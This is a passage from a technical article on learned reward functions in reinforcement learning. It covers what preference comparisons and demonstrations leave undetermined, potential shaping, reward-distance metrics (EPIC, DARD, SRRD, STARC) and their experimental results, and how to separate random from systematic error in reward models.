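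On the gridworld, comparisons determine the reward up to a constant added to every step. Suppose the agent stands still for all k steps in one clip, and in another stands still on the same square for k − 1 steps and then moves. The summed rewards differ only in the last step, so the choice probabilities determine the reward for moving relative to staying. Comparing clips of standing still on different squares then determines how the rewards on those squares differ. The constant remains undetermined because it changes the summed rewards of all clips of equal length by the same amount.

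This argument assumes that the labeller chooses according to the formula, with probabilities that depend on the summed true reward. If the labeller is instead a program that always picks the clip with the higher sum, its choices reveal only the order of the sums. They don't determine the scale of the reward, and individual values may have some room to vary. The choice of clips also affects what is left undetermined. For example, when people compare only whole answers to the same prompt, a language reward model can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any comparison.

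None of this is a reason to expect arbitrary shaping in a reward learned from varied clips. Too few comparisons do leave some combinations of reward values undetermined, but which ones depends on the clips the labeller happened to see, and nothing makes them likely to take the form of potential shaping. Limited data or imperfect fitting therefore explains the noisy DRLHP plots better than a potential that the comparisons left undetermined.

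### Comparisons judged by regret

Knox and colleagues propose a rival model in which people judge a clip by its regret, the return its decisions gave up, rather than by the reward in it. Under this model, a person can prefer a clip with no reward if the agent is heading in the right direction.

With deterministic dynamics and V* as the best possible return from each state, the optimal advantage of a step is

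A*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

The sum of the advantages in a clip is the negative of its regret, so DRLHP, when fitted to judgements based on regret, learns A*, which is the true reward shaped with Φ = V*.

With the optimal advantages found earlier for the five-state example (−0.9 on A→C, −0.63 on A→E and 0 on every other step), the two models predict different choices:

| First clip | Second clip | Prefers first, judged by reward | Prefers first, judged by regret |
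|---|---|---|---|
| B→D | C→D | 73% | 50% |
| A→B | A→C | 50% | 71% |
| A→B→D | A→C→D | 73% | 71% |

The models differ little on the whole routes, so comparisons of complete runs would hardly separate them, but comparisons of the shorter clips do. A person who judges by regret has no preference between B→D and C→D, because the agent had no better option in either clip. The same person prefers A→B to A→C, even though neither step earns any reward.

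Regret labels give a reason to expect shaping in the learned reward, but only with one particular potential. A reward fitted to these labels should be close to zero on every best action and negative on all other actions, up to a constant. Random noise doesn't match that pattern any better than it matches the true reward.

Shaping the true reward with the optimal value function gives the optimal advantage function, so the value-shaped comparisons in Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car experiment fit the regret model. Jenner and Gleave did not present the comparisons as a test of that model. The noise that remained after simplification probably had another source.

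The free constant causes more trouble under the regret model. Clips of equal length determine only differences between advantages, so the best action's fitted advantage may not be zero, as it should be. An agent that uses the fitted function as its reward may then gain more reward by prolonging the task. Knox and colleagues concluded that using the advantage function as a reward does little harm once one deals with this problem. They still consider it simpler and better to skip the second round of training and have the agent take the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state.

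### Offsets that depend only on the state

Demonstrations leave another quantity free that is easy to confuse with shaping. Adding a number c(s) to the action values Q(s, a) of every action in a state changes none of the expert's choices there. Adding c(s) to the rewards of those actions is a different operation. It counts as shaping only if some potential satisfies

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = c(s)

for every next state s′. All the states that can follow s would then need the same potential, and few potentials satisfy this throughout an environment.

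In the five-state example, adding 1.2 to every reward for leaving C doesn't change what the agent does in C, because it has only one action there. But the route through C now returns 1.08, more than the 0.9 for the route through B, so the optimal policy switches to the route through C.

The confusion can arise when a method learns action values or preferences and then uses them as rewards. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy by learning an energy for each state and action, where a low energy means the expert is likely to take the action. If the expert is entropy-regularised, Q(s, a) equals −λ times the energy plus an unknown offset for each state. The energy ranks the actions within a state correctly but does not determine whether one state is better than another. Ji and colleagues warn that this offset is not in general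 potential shaping and may change the optimal policy in multi-step tasks.

They subtract a baseline in each state before using the energy to train an agent further. This removes the unknown offset, but the choice of baseline still matters if the result is used as the whole reward. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) gives λ log π(a|s), which is the true reward plus shaping. If the baseline is instead the plain average of Q over actions, the best action gets a positive score wherever the Q-values differ, so an agent could gain by prolonging the task.

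### Choosing and combining data sources

Skalse and colleagues apply the same analysis to the uses of a reward. A data source is good enough for a given use if that use tolerates every change that the data leave free. For training an agent under unchanged dynamics, and with unlimited data that cover every reachable step, the arguments above give this comparison:

| Training data | What remains free | Effect on the optimal policies |
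|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | Any reward that makes the expert's actions optimal | Other policies may become optimal too |
| Entropy-regularised expert, λ known | The potential, and rewards in unreachable states | None from the usual start |
| Varied clips of equal length, judged by reward | A constant added to every step | None in an endless task, possible harm in one that ends |
| The same clips, judged by regret | A constant added to the advantage function | None in an endless task, possible harm in one that ends |

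Combining two data sources leaves free only the changes to the reward that both sources would leave free individually. A designer with demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert could therefore add comparisons to determine the potential. On the grid, those comparisons would have to supply 99 differences between potentials, instead of the 499 differences between reward values needed if comparisons were the only data.

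The combination works only if the designer knows how people judge the clips. If people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by reward, the comparisons fix the potential at V*. The learned reward is then the advantage function, which is a shaped version of the true reward and so also agrees with the demonstrations. The designer could not tell from either data source that the learned reward was an advantage function rather than the true reward.

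## Which remaining differences change behaviour

Noise that remains after shaping is removed may still be harmless, because some other changes to a reward also leave every policy's return the same. A learned reward that differs from the true one only by shaping can still lead to a worse agent, for example if the agent trains with a different discount factor from the one used in the shaping. Most learned rewards fit neither case exactly and are slightly wrong in many places. Researchers have devised distances between reward functions to estimate the damage from such errors without training an agent.

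### Harmless differences that are not shaping

S′-redistribution keeps an action's average reward the same, but it can look like a serious error. Suppose the agent in the five-state example has two actions at A. The gamble leads to B or C with equal probability and has an expected return of 0.45, while the safe action always leads to E and returns 0.27. If the learned reward is too high by 1 on the step from A to B and too low by 1 on the step from A to C, the two errors average out and every policy keeps its expected return. Yet the difference between the learned and true rewards has a curl of 2, more than twice the largest curl in the true reward, so no potential can remove the error and it would stand out on any plot.

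The error averages out only when the gamble is as likely to reach B as not. If the gamble reaches B with probability p, its expected return is 0.9p under the true reward and 2.9p − 1 under the learned one. The gamble is the better action under the true reward when p is above 0.30, but an agent trained on the learned reward takes it only when p is above about 0.44. At p = 0.4, the agent therefore chooses the safe action and loses 0.09 in expected true return.

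With fixed dynamics, very little of a reward function affects behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that removing shaping and S′-redistribution leaves |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On the 10 by 10 grid with five actions in every state, a network that takes a state, an action and a next state can output 50,000 values. Of these degrees of freedom, 49,500 correspond to steps that cannot happen, 100 correspond to shaping, and only 400 affect how policies rank.

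Some differences change the ranking of policies but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy under one of them switches to a row with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which has a penalty of 4. Watching trained agents on the grid without slips would not reveal the difference. The blocked route to B, described earlier, is a similar case.

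### Shaping that does harm

Shaping cancels only if the agent trains with the discount factor in the shaping formula. If the shaping uses γ and the agent uses β, each state the agent visits at step t (after the start) leaves behind

βᵗ⁻¹(γ − β)Φ(sₜ).

The agent therefore receives a bonus or penalty for each visit, in proportion to the state's potential. Reversing the signs of the earlier potentials in the five-state example gives Φ = −5 at B, 3 at C, −1 at E and −2 at A. With the matching discount factor of 0.9, the routes through B, C and E return 2.9, 2.0 and 2.27, each exactly 2 more than under the true reward. If the agent trains with 0.75 instead, the returns become 2.0, 2.45 and 2.08, so it goes through C and earns no true reward. C overtakes B once the discount factor falls below 0.8, so a modest mismatch is enough to change the agent's choice. Such mismatches can easily occur when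 engineers tune the discount factor as a training setting after the reward has been learned.

A non-zero potential at the end of a task does harm even when the discount factors agree. Imagine a robot one step from an exit, with γ = 0.9. The task ends when the robot leaves, and the true reward is 1 for leaving and 0 for every other step. Suppose the learned reward also contains shaping from a potential that is −5 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. Leaving now earns

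1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5,

while waiting earns 0, so the best policy is never to leave. In an endless task the robot would remain at the exit, where every further step earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. At the moment of leaving, those later payments are worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, which brings the total back to 1. Ending the task cuts off the repayment. A designer who suspects this problem can let runs continue at the exit, provided that the learned reward is reliable there.

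Shaping can change the policy that training finds even when it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which agents learned to reach a random goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6 on average, while those trained on the same reward with distance-based shaping scored 12.0. Since equivalence works in both directions, one can also read this as a warning that subtracting a helpful potential can hurt training, here lowering the average score by a fifth. On a second task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the corresponding scores were 82.4 and 78.4, too close to separate given the variation between runs.

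### EPIC distance and its regret bound

To calculate an EPIC distance, Gleave and colleagues put both rewards in the canonical form described earlier and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between them over a coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A distance D corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 − 2D², so a distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98.

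EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a substitute reward is within ε of the true reward, then a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε.

The distance comes with a limit on regret. If R is the true reward and an agent follows the best policy under the learned one, then

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

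where ‖R‖₂, the L₂ norm, measures the overall size of the true reward. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The task is endless and discounted, with finitely many states and actions and the same γ for both rewards.
- Each of the two policies in the comparison is exactly optimal for its own reward, so the bound does not cover failures of training.
- At every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it.

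The result holds for any dynamics that satisfy the third condition, including untested ones. Gleave and colleagues also prove a version for continuous tasks, which assumes that rewards change smoothly and replaces K with a measure of the distance between the distributions.

In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a reward norm of 1, K = 2 and a distance of 0.0687, which preference learning achieved in the experiment below, the upper bound on regret is about 220. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size, every return lies between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 whatever the distance is. To guarantee a regret of at most 10, the distance would have to be about 0.003, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99998.

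K = 2 is also an optimistic assumption. In the gridworld, an optimal agent reaches the goal and stays there, so from then on it makes a single transition with probability 1. K can be 2 only if that one transition has half the weight in the coverage distribution. If all 500 possible transitions have equal weight, K is 500 and the bound rises to about 55,000.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to the reward norm in the formula because it can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Shaping also changes the norm but not the regret. In the five-state table, the shaped reward has about seven times the norm of the true reward, so using the shaped reward as the reference would make the bound about seven times looser for the same learned reward.

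A large distance does not prove that a learned reward is harmful either. Gleave and colleagues explain why no reward distance can give a minimum regret that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the two rewards are. Any minimum regret therefore has to take the environment's dynamics into account.

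### Distances and returns in PointMaze

Because the bound is so loose, the support for using EPIC comes mostly from experiments. In PointMaze, a simulated point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data: one by regression on the true reward values, one from preferences and two with AIRL. They also designed a fifth reward, called Mirage, to make the distances fail. It matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal.

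They measured each reward's distance from the true one on transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. The table shows returns under the true reward, averaged over nine training runs.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
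|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Under random-policy coverage, the correlation with the true reward is about 0.99 for the preference reward, 0.35 for state-only AIRL and −0.20 for state-action AIRL. In both mazes, the distances clearly separate the two usable learned rewards from the two AIRL rewards. Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret fell together during reward model training.

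The distances do not give a finer ranking. The preference reward is farther from the true reward than the regression reward is, yet agents trained on it did better in the test maze. They also did better than agents trained on the true reward, with non-overlapping 95% intervals for the returns. Part of the return therefore depends on how easy a reward is to train on, which EPIC does not measure.

The AIRL results are odd because AIRL had already produced good agents. The policies trained alongside the two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the training maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the original policies make but fail on those a new agent encounters.

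That explanation fits AIRL's training procedure, which alternates between updating the reward and updating the agent. Late in training the agent rarely visits bad states, so little in the data keeps their scores low. A new agent starts with random behaviour and reaches those states immediately. But if the AIRL rewards were accurate near the expert's route, their distances in the expert-coverage column should be small, and they are 0.52 and 0.93. Perhaps a reward can keep a good policy in place without resembling the true reward, or perhaps EPIC's use of impossible steps inflates these distances. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

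In either case, an AIRL agent that performs well is not evidence that the learned reward is good. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward or interpret its noise has to test the reward itself.

### What Mirage shows about coverage

Under random-policy coverage, Mirage has a smaller distance than any of the learned rewards, but agents trained on it do about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The mirage is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so the random policy seldom reaches it, and the expert gains nothing by going there. Training steers agents toward high rewards, so they find the error that sampling missed. The mixture of the two policies reaches the area more often, because the expert gets past the wall and the random policy then wanders. With the mixture, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397, about the same as for state-only AIRL.

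A wide confidence interval around an EPIC distance is sometimes a warning. For the four learned rewards, the 95% interval is within 1% of the estimate. For Mirage under random coverage, it runs from 0.003 to 0.035, which suggests that a few rare transitions have a large effect. Under expert coverage, though, both ends are below 0.0001, so a designer would see nothing wrong.

Poor coverage of transitions can also make a good reward look bad. Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square that did not contain the goal. On those transitions, the regression reward's distance from the true reward rose to 0.71, the same as for state-only AIRL. The true reward probably varies so little within the square that small errors dominate the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible transitions, without giving weight to impossible ones such as jumps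 across the maze.

They also tried a distance closer to the residual as used here. It uses a neural network for the potential, searches for the potential and scale that bring one reward as close as possible to the other, and divides the remaining difference by its value for an all-zero reward. On a simple task where a point moves along a line, the search returned a distance of 0.58 for two rewards that differ only by shaping, when the correct value is 0. In PointMaze with expert coverage, it gave the preference reward a distance of 1.33, above the theoretical maximum of 1. These failures support the earlier doubt about Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car search, which also used small neural networks. The search also took over eight hours for 25 comparisons, against 17 seconds for a quick version of EPIC.

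### Keeping to steps that can happen

Wulfe and colleagues set out to avoid EPIC's reliance on impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the correlation step but replaces the canonical form with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

As before, A is a random action. S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′ in one step. Shaping still cancels, because the potentials of s, s′, S′ and S″ each appear twice with opposite signs. Only the last term can involve impossible steps, since S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′, though S′ and S″ are at least close together.

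Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on the two tasks described above. One of their rewards is the shaped true reward with random noise added in place of its values on impossible steps. It is about the clearest case of harmless noise one could construct. The distances here use random-policy coverage:

| Task and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
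| Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm, noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Arm, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On the bouncing-balls task, EPIC gives large distances to rewards that train excellent agents. To check whether impossible steps were the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on randomly paired states, the kind of step EPIC uses, and its EPIC distance was only 0.014. On the arm task, the preference reward is closer to the true reward under EPIC than the regression reward is, although agents trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much.

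DARD gets the order right in both tasks, but its size is a poor predictor of how much return falls. On the arm task, return falls by 60% when DARD rises from 0.050 to 0.064. With the bouncing balls, return falls by only 10% when DARD rises from 0.028 to 0.110.

DARD needs a model of the dynamics and assumes the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. Dynamics models that Wulfe and colleagues trained gave similar distances in most cases. A more serious weakness appeared in PointMaze, where a single step changes so little that all the steps DARD compares have almost the same reward, and small errors in the reward model dominate. For a regression reward under random coverage, DARD gave a distance of 0.195, while EPIC gave 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times longer, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. Slight noise can therefore produce a large DARD distance in tasks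 with short time steps and smooth rewards, which are common in robotics.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that DARD has no regret bound and that its transformed reward is not always a shaped version of the original. They show that impossible steps can still affect DARD. In their example, an agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two rewards that are both zero on every possible step, and differ only on impossible ones, have a positive DARD distance.

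### Comparing rewards from sparse data

A different problem arises when rewards exist only as values in a data set, with no function to query. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* illustrates it with a 10 by 10 grid. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The usual estimate of EPIC sums the rewards in the data but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. When most are missing, the averages are wrong and the shaping no longer cancels.

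The paper measures this with eight states, a true reward of 1 on every step and random potentials. A good canonical form should give the same value whatever the potential. With every transition present, the EPIC estimates for one step did not vary. Their standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

The paper proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which averages over steps that tend to appear in the data. It starts from the states that follow s, the states that follow s′ and all the recorded transitions, then adds four terms to cancel the remaining shaping. Six of the eight terms in the final formula use steps that follow the dynamics. The other two may need steps missing from the data, but each shares a group of steps with another term, so some of the required data should be available. In the eight-state test, SRRD and DARD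 both varied less than EPIC.

A theorem in the paper compares how much shaping the three estimates leave behind, assuming that steps following the dynamics are almost never missing. The paper also proves that regret approaches zero as the SRRD distance does. In its experiments, which range from gridworlds to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital data, SRRD outperformed EPIC and DARD when transitions were sparse. One test used rewards learned from the behaviour of different agents to identify which agent each reward came from. Rewards from the same agent were closer together under SRRD than under EPIC or DARD, and rewards from different agents were farther apart. This helps classify behaviour but doesn't test regret, because two rewards can be easy to tell apart and still lead to equally good policies.

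SRRD's benefit is less direct for a reward network. The problem is unreliable values rather than missing ones, because the network gives a value for every step. SRRD should still help to the extent that it relies on steps like those in the training data.

### STARC and two-sided guarantees

STARC distances are designed to be zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, for example with the value-function method described earlier. They then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. For the gamble with errors of +1 and −1, the STARC distance is therefore zero while the odds are even and positive if they change.

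The guarantees concern any change of policy that looks harmless under the learned reward. Let J be the true expected return, and let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest values that any policy can reach. If the learned reward gives policy π₂ at least as high a return as policy π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U (J_max − J_min) d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a guarantee in the other direction. For every pair of rewards, some such change of policy loses at least L (J_max − J_min) d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

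The lower limit is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' argument, because a STARC distance is defined for one particular set of dynamics. In their environment with random next states, all policies have the same return, so the STARC distance is zero.

Skalse and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy makes it. A reward therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and only the part along which policies can differ matters. The angle between two such directions determines how much an agent can raise its return under one reward while lowering it under the other.

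This definition of loss is stricter than the regret used so far. In the five-state example, an error of 0.5 on the step from C to D leaves the best route unchanged, so its regret is zero. But an agent that goes through B 29% of the time and through E otherwise has a true return of 0.45. The route through C also returns 0.45 under the learned reward, so the agent could switch to it without lowering its return under the learned reward. Its true return would then drop to 0, a loss of half the range from 0 to 0.9. The stricter measure suits agents that stop training before they reach the optimum, as most do, but it may rule out a reward that would have worked for an agent that does find the best policy.

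Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated decision processes with 32 states and four actions. They measured how closely each distance tracked the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version that measures size and distance in the same way. Using absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norms can matter more than the canonical form. With one choice, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

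These tests used exact calculations, which are impossible in large tasks. Large tasks require training a network to estimate a value function, and the 2025 sparsity paper argues that this uses up much of the computation saved by not training an agent. Estimation errors can also be large. On a simulated arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a randomly shaped copy of itself. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they cannot show that a noisy learned reward is close to the true one, because even a perfect copy with added shaping gets a large estimated distance.

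## Telling random error from systematic error

The distances in the previous section estimate how much harm a wrong reward might do. A designer who wants to repair the reward also needs to know what caused the error. Collecting more comparisons or averaging several trained networks reduces random error, but correcting systematic error requires different data, a different model or different annotators. Jenner and Gleave write that learned rewards "may be noisy or contain systematic errors", but their experiments do not separate the two.

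### Why one learned reward is not enough

Shaping analysis separates the values in a reward that some potential can reproduce from those that none can, regardless of what caused them. Suppose a learned reward in the five-state example is 0.5 too high on the step from C to D. The resulting curls are 0.45 whether a few careless labels caused the error or every labeller wrongly believed that C was a good place to be.

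The cause of the shaping part is also uncertain. It could come from a potential that depends on the network's initial weights, in which case it would change from one training run to the next. It could also come from the optimal value function, which Knox and colleagues expect human comparisons to put into the reward, in which case it would recur in every run.

The smoothness of a plotted error doesn't show whether it is random or systematic either. Random initial weights can produce a smooth error that differs between runs, and a model that reacts to a flickering detail in the image can produce a jagged error that recurs across runs.

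### Relearning the reward

To separate the two kinds of error, one has to learn the reward more than once:

1. Train K versions of the reward from scratch, each with a new random seed and newly collected data.
2. Put every version into the same canonical form, using the same discount factor and the same weights on the steps. This removes any differences in potential.
3. Rescale the versions to a common size.
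4. Average them, and subtract the average from each version to see what varies.

If the true reward is known, as in experiments with synthetic labels, the error splits exactly. Write Cₖ for the canonical form of version k, M for the average of all K versions and T for the canonical form of the true reward. Then

(1/K) Σ ‖Cₖ − T‖² = ‖M − T‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖Cₖ − M‖².

The left side is the average squared residual. The first term on the right measures the error that the versions share, and the second measures the error that varies between them.

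Suppose a designer relearns the five-state reward four times and computes how much more the route through B returns than the route through C. Shaping can't change this difference, which is 0.9 under the true reward. The four learned rewards give 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.45. Their average squared error is 0.215, of which 0.2025 comes from the error they share and 0.0125 from variation among them.

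An average of only four versions still contains some random error. The usual correction estimates the random variance as Σ ‖Cₖ − M‖² / (K − 1), which is 0.0167 here, and subtracts 1/K of it from the shared term, leaving 0.198. Taking square roots gives a systematic error of about 0.45 and a random error in a single version of typically about 0.13. More data of the same kind would reduce only the random error.

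If the designer rescales each version by dividing it by its overall size, the real signal shrinks because noise counts towards that size. When the noise and the signal are equal in size, the signal falls to 71% of its proper size, and the shortfall looks like a systematic error. When the true reward is available, it is better to scale each version so that its component along the true reward has the right length.

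The result also depends on what the designer changes between runs. If only the seeds change, a random error caused by the particular comparisons collected appears in every version and looks systematic. Resampling those comparisons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because no resample contains a clip that was never collected. In DRLHP the agent produces the clips, so a full repetition has to include a new agent. The designer can narrow down the source of an error by changing the seeds, then also the data, then also the annotators, and comparing the results at each step.

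If half the networks learn one rule and half learn another, their average may match neither. Jenner and Gleave suggest that EPIC distances could help cluster several learned rewards, which would reveal such a split.

EPIC distances also give an estimate of shared error when the true reward is known. The EPIC distance is half the straight-line distance between two standardised rewards, so ordinary geometry applies. Let a and b be the distances of two learned rewards from the true one, and c the distance between them. If the two errors are unrelated, they are at right angles and c² = a² + b². Shared error makes c smaller than this, and (a² + b² − c²)/2 measures it.

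### When every version is wrong in the same way

Outside experiments, nobody has T, so the designer can measure only how much the versions vary. In the example above, the four estimates are close to 0.45, so the designer might reasonably conclude that the gap is 0.45, give or take 0.07, and would have no evidence from the versions that the true gap is twice as large.

A bias the annotators share produces this kind of agreement. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) simulates a labeller who gives less weight to the early part of each run. Every reward trained on that labeller's choices would tend to undervalue early events. Testing the rewards on more comparisons by the same labeller wouldn't reveal this, because those comparisons contain the same bias.

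A second group of annotators, or a second type of data such as demonstrations, helps only if its biases differ from those in the original data. Someone can also write test cases whose correct answer is obvious, but they must first suspect a particular mistake.

### Testing a suspected rule with edited inputs

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to find suspected errors in learned reward models. They trained the models by regression on the true rewards of an expert's transitions, so label noise could not explain any errors. In the gridworld described earlier, the true reward depends on where the goal block was before the step and whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency map showed that the model relied almost entirely on the image after the step, so it could not be computing the reward by that rule.

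They guessed that the reward model followed the rule described earlier, 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise, and tested this on edited images. With no goal block, the output was close to 1, although the correct answer was 0. With many goal blocks, the output was a large negative number.

In Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, while blurring the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest. The results differ because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward, while Breakout updates it one frame later, too late to help the prediction. The model receives the last four frames, so in Seaquest it only has to detect a change in the score's pixels.

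Removing the score therefore took away the Seaquest model's main source of information, which explains the noisy output described earlier. Michaud and colleagues trained agents with and without the score on screen:

| Game | Score on screen | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
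| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The noisy reward still trained a partly successful agent. Judged by the last column, that agent did best of the four, although removing the score also nearly halved the return of the agent trained on the true reward. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of any difference is due to chance.

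Seaquest also shows that the look of noise does not reliably reveal its cause. The jagged output came from a rule the model would probably learn again, because the score predicts reward so well. The model's exact outputs on images without the score may well change from one training run to the next, since no training image determined them. Michaud and colleagues do not report retraining the model, which would have tested both guesses.

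### Why random error in a frozen reward does harm

Engineers often treat random error as less serious than systematic error because it averages out, which is true of noise that changes on every visit. If a sensor adds a new random error with mean zero to each reward, every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy stays the same, although learning takes longer.

A trained reward network no longer changes, so it makes the same error every time the agent visits a given situation. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an agent can stay on one square forever. If errors are drawn independently at each step with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their discounted total has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 7. A fixed error of 2.5 on that square adds 250 to the discounted total.

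An agent that maximizes learned reward tends to pick options whose reward is overestimated. If 100 options are equally good and each one's learned reward has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero, the agent picks the option with the largest error. By the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, that error averages about 2.5 standard deviations. With 10 options it averages 1.5, and with ten billion it averages 6.4. The average error over all the options is still zero, so a test on randomly chosen options would find no bias.

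*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to disappoint even if the original estimates were unbiased. The effect weakens when one option is clearly better. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows this for three options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. If the true values are equal, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 on average. If they are spaced 1 apart, it is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are spaced 3 apart, the average error falls to 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

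Overrating one of 100 equally good options does no harm, because any choice would have been as good. Suppose instead that the true values of the 100 options also vary normally, with a standard deviation of 1. The best option is then worth 2.51 on average, and an agent that picks the option with the highest reward gets one worth 2.51/√(1 + v) on average, where v is the variance of the reward's error. The table assumes that each version of the reward has an error variance of 1.

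| Reward the agent follows | True value of its choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Average of 5 versions, all error random | 2.29 | 0.22 |
| Average of 5 versions, half the error variance shared | 1.98 | 0.53 |
| Average of very many versions, half shared | 2.05 | 0.46 |

Averaging five versions of the reward model removes most of the loss if their errors are independent, but much less if the versions share half of their error variance. It is therefore useful to measure the independent and shared errors separately before training more versions.

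Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves less reliable estimates further. In the 100-option case every estimate is equally reliable, so the correction makes the agent's expectations realistic without changing its choice. It changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others, as happens when some situations are rare in the training data.

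In practice, neighbouring states tend to have similar errors, which reduces the number of independent chances for a large one. But neural networks can make far larger errors away from their training data than a normal distribution fitted to their errors on that data would suggest.

### Accurate on test data, wrong under optimisation

An agent can also exploit a systematic error, even when the reward model has a good test score. In the five-state example, suppose the step from C to D makes up 1% of the test data, and the learned reward is 1.5 too high on that step and correct everywhere else. The average absolute error is only 0.015, but as shown earlier, the error on that step sends the agent through C for no true return.

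The route through C overtakes the route through B only if the error is larger than 1. An average error below 0.01 would therefore rule out this failure. If the step made up only 0.01% of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. For a given data set that covers every step, a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but no single threshold works for all data sets.

Tien and colleagues produced such failures in simulated robot tasks. They trained reward networks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons per task, then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The first number in each pair below is for agents trained on the learned reward.

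| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
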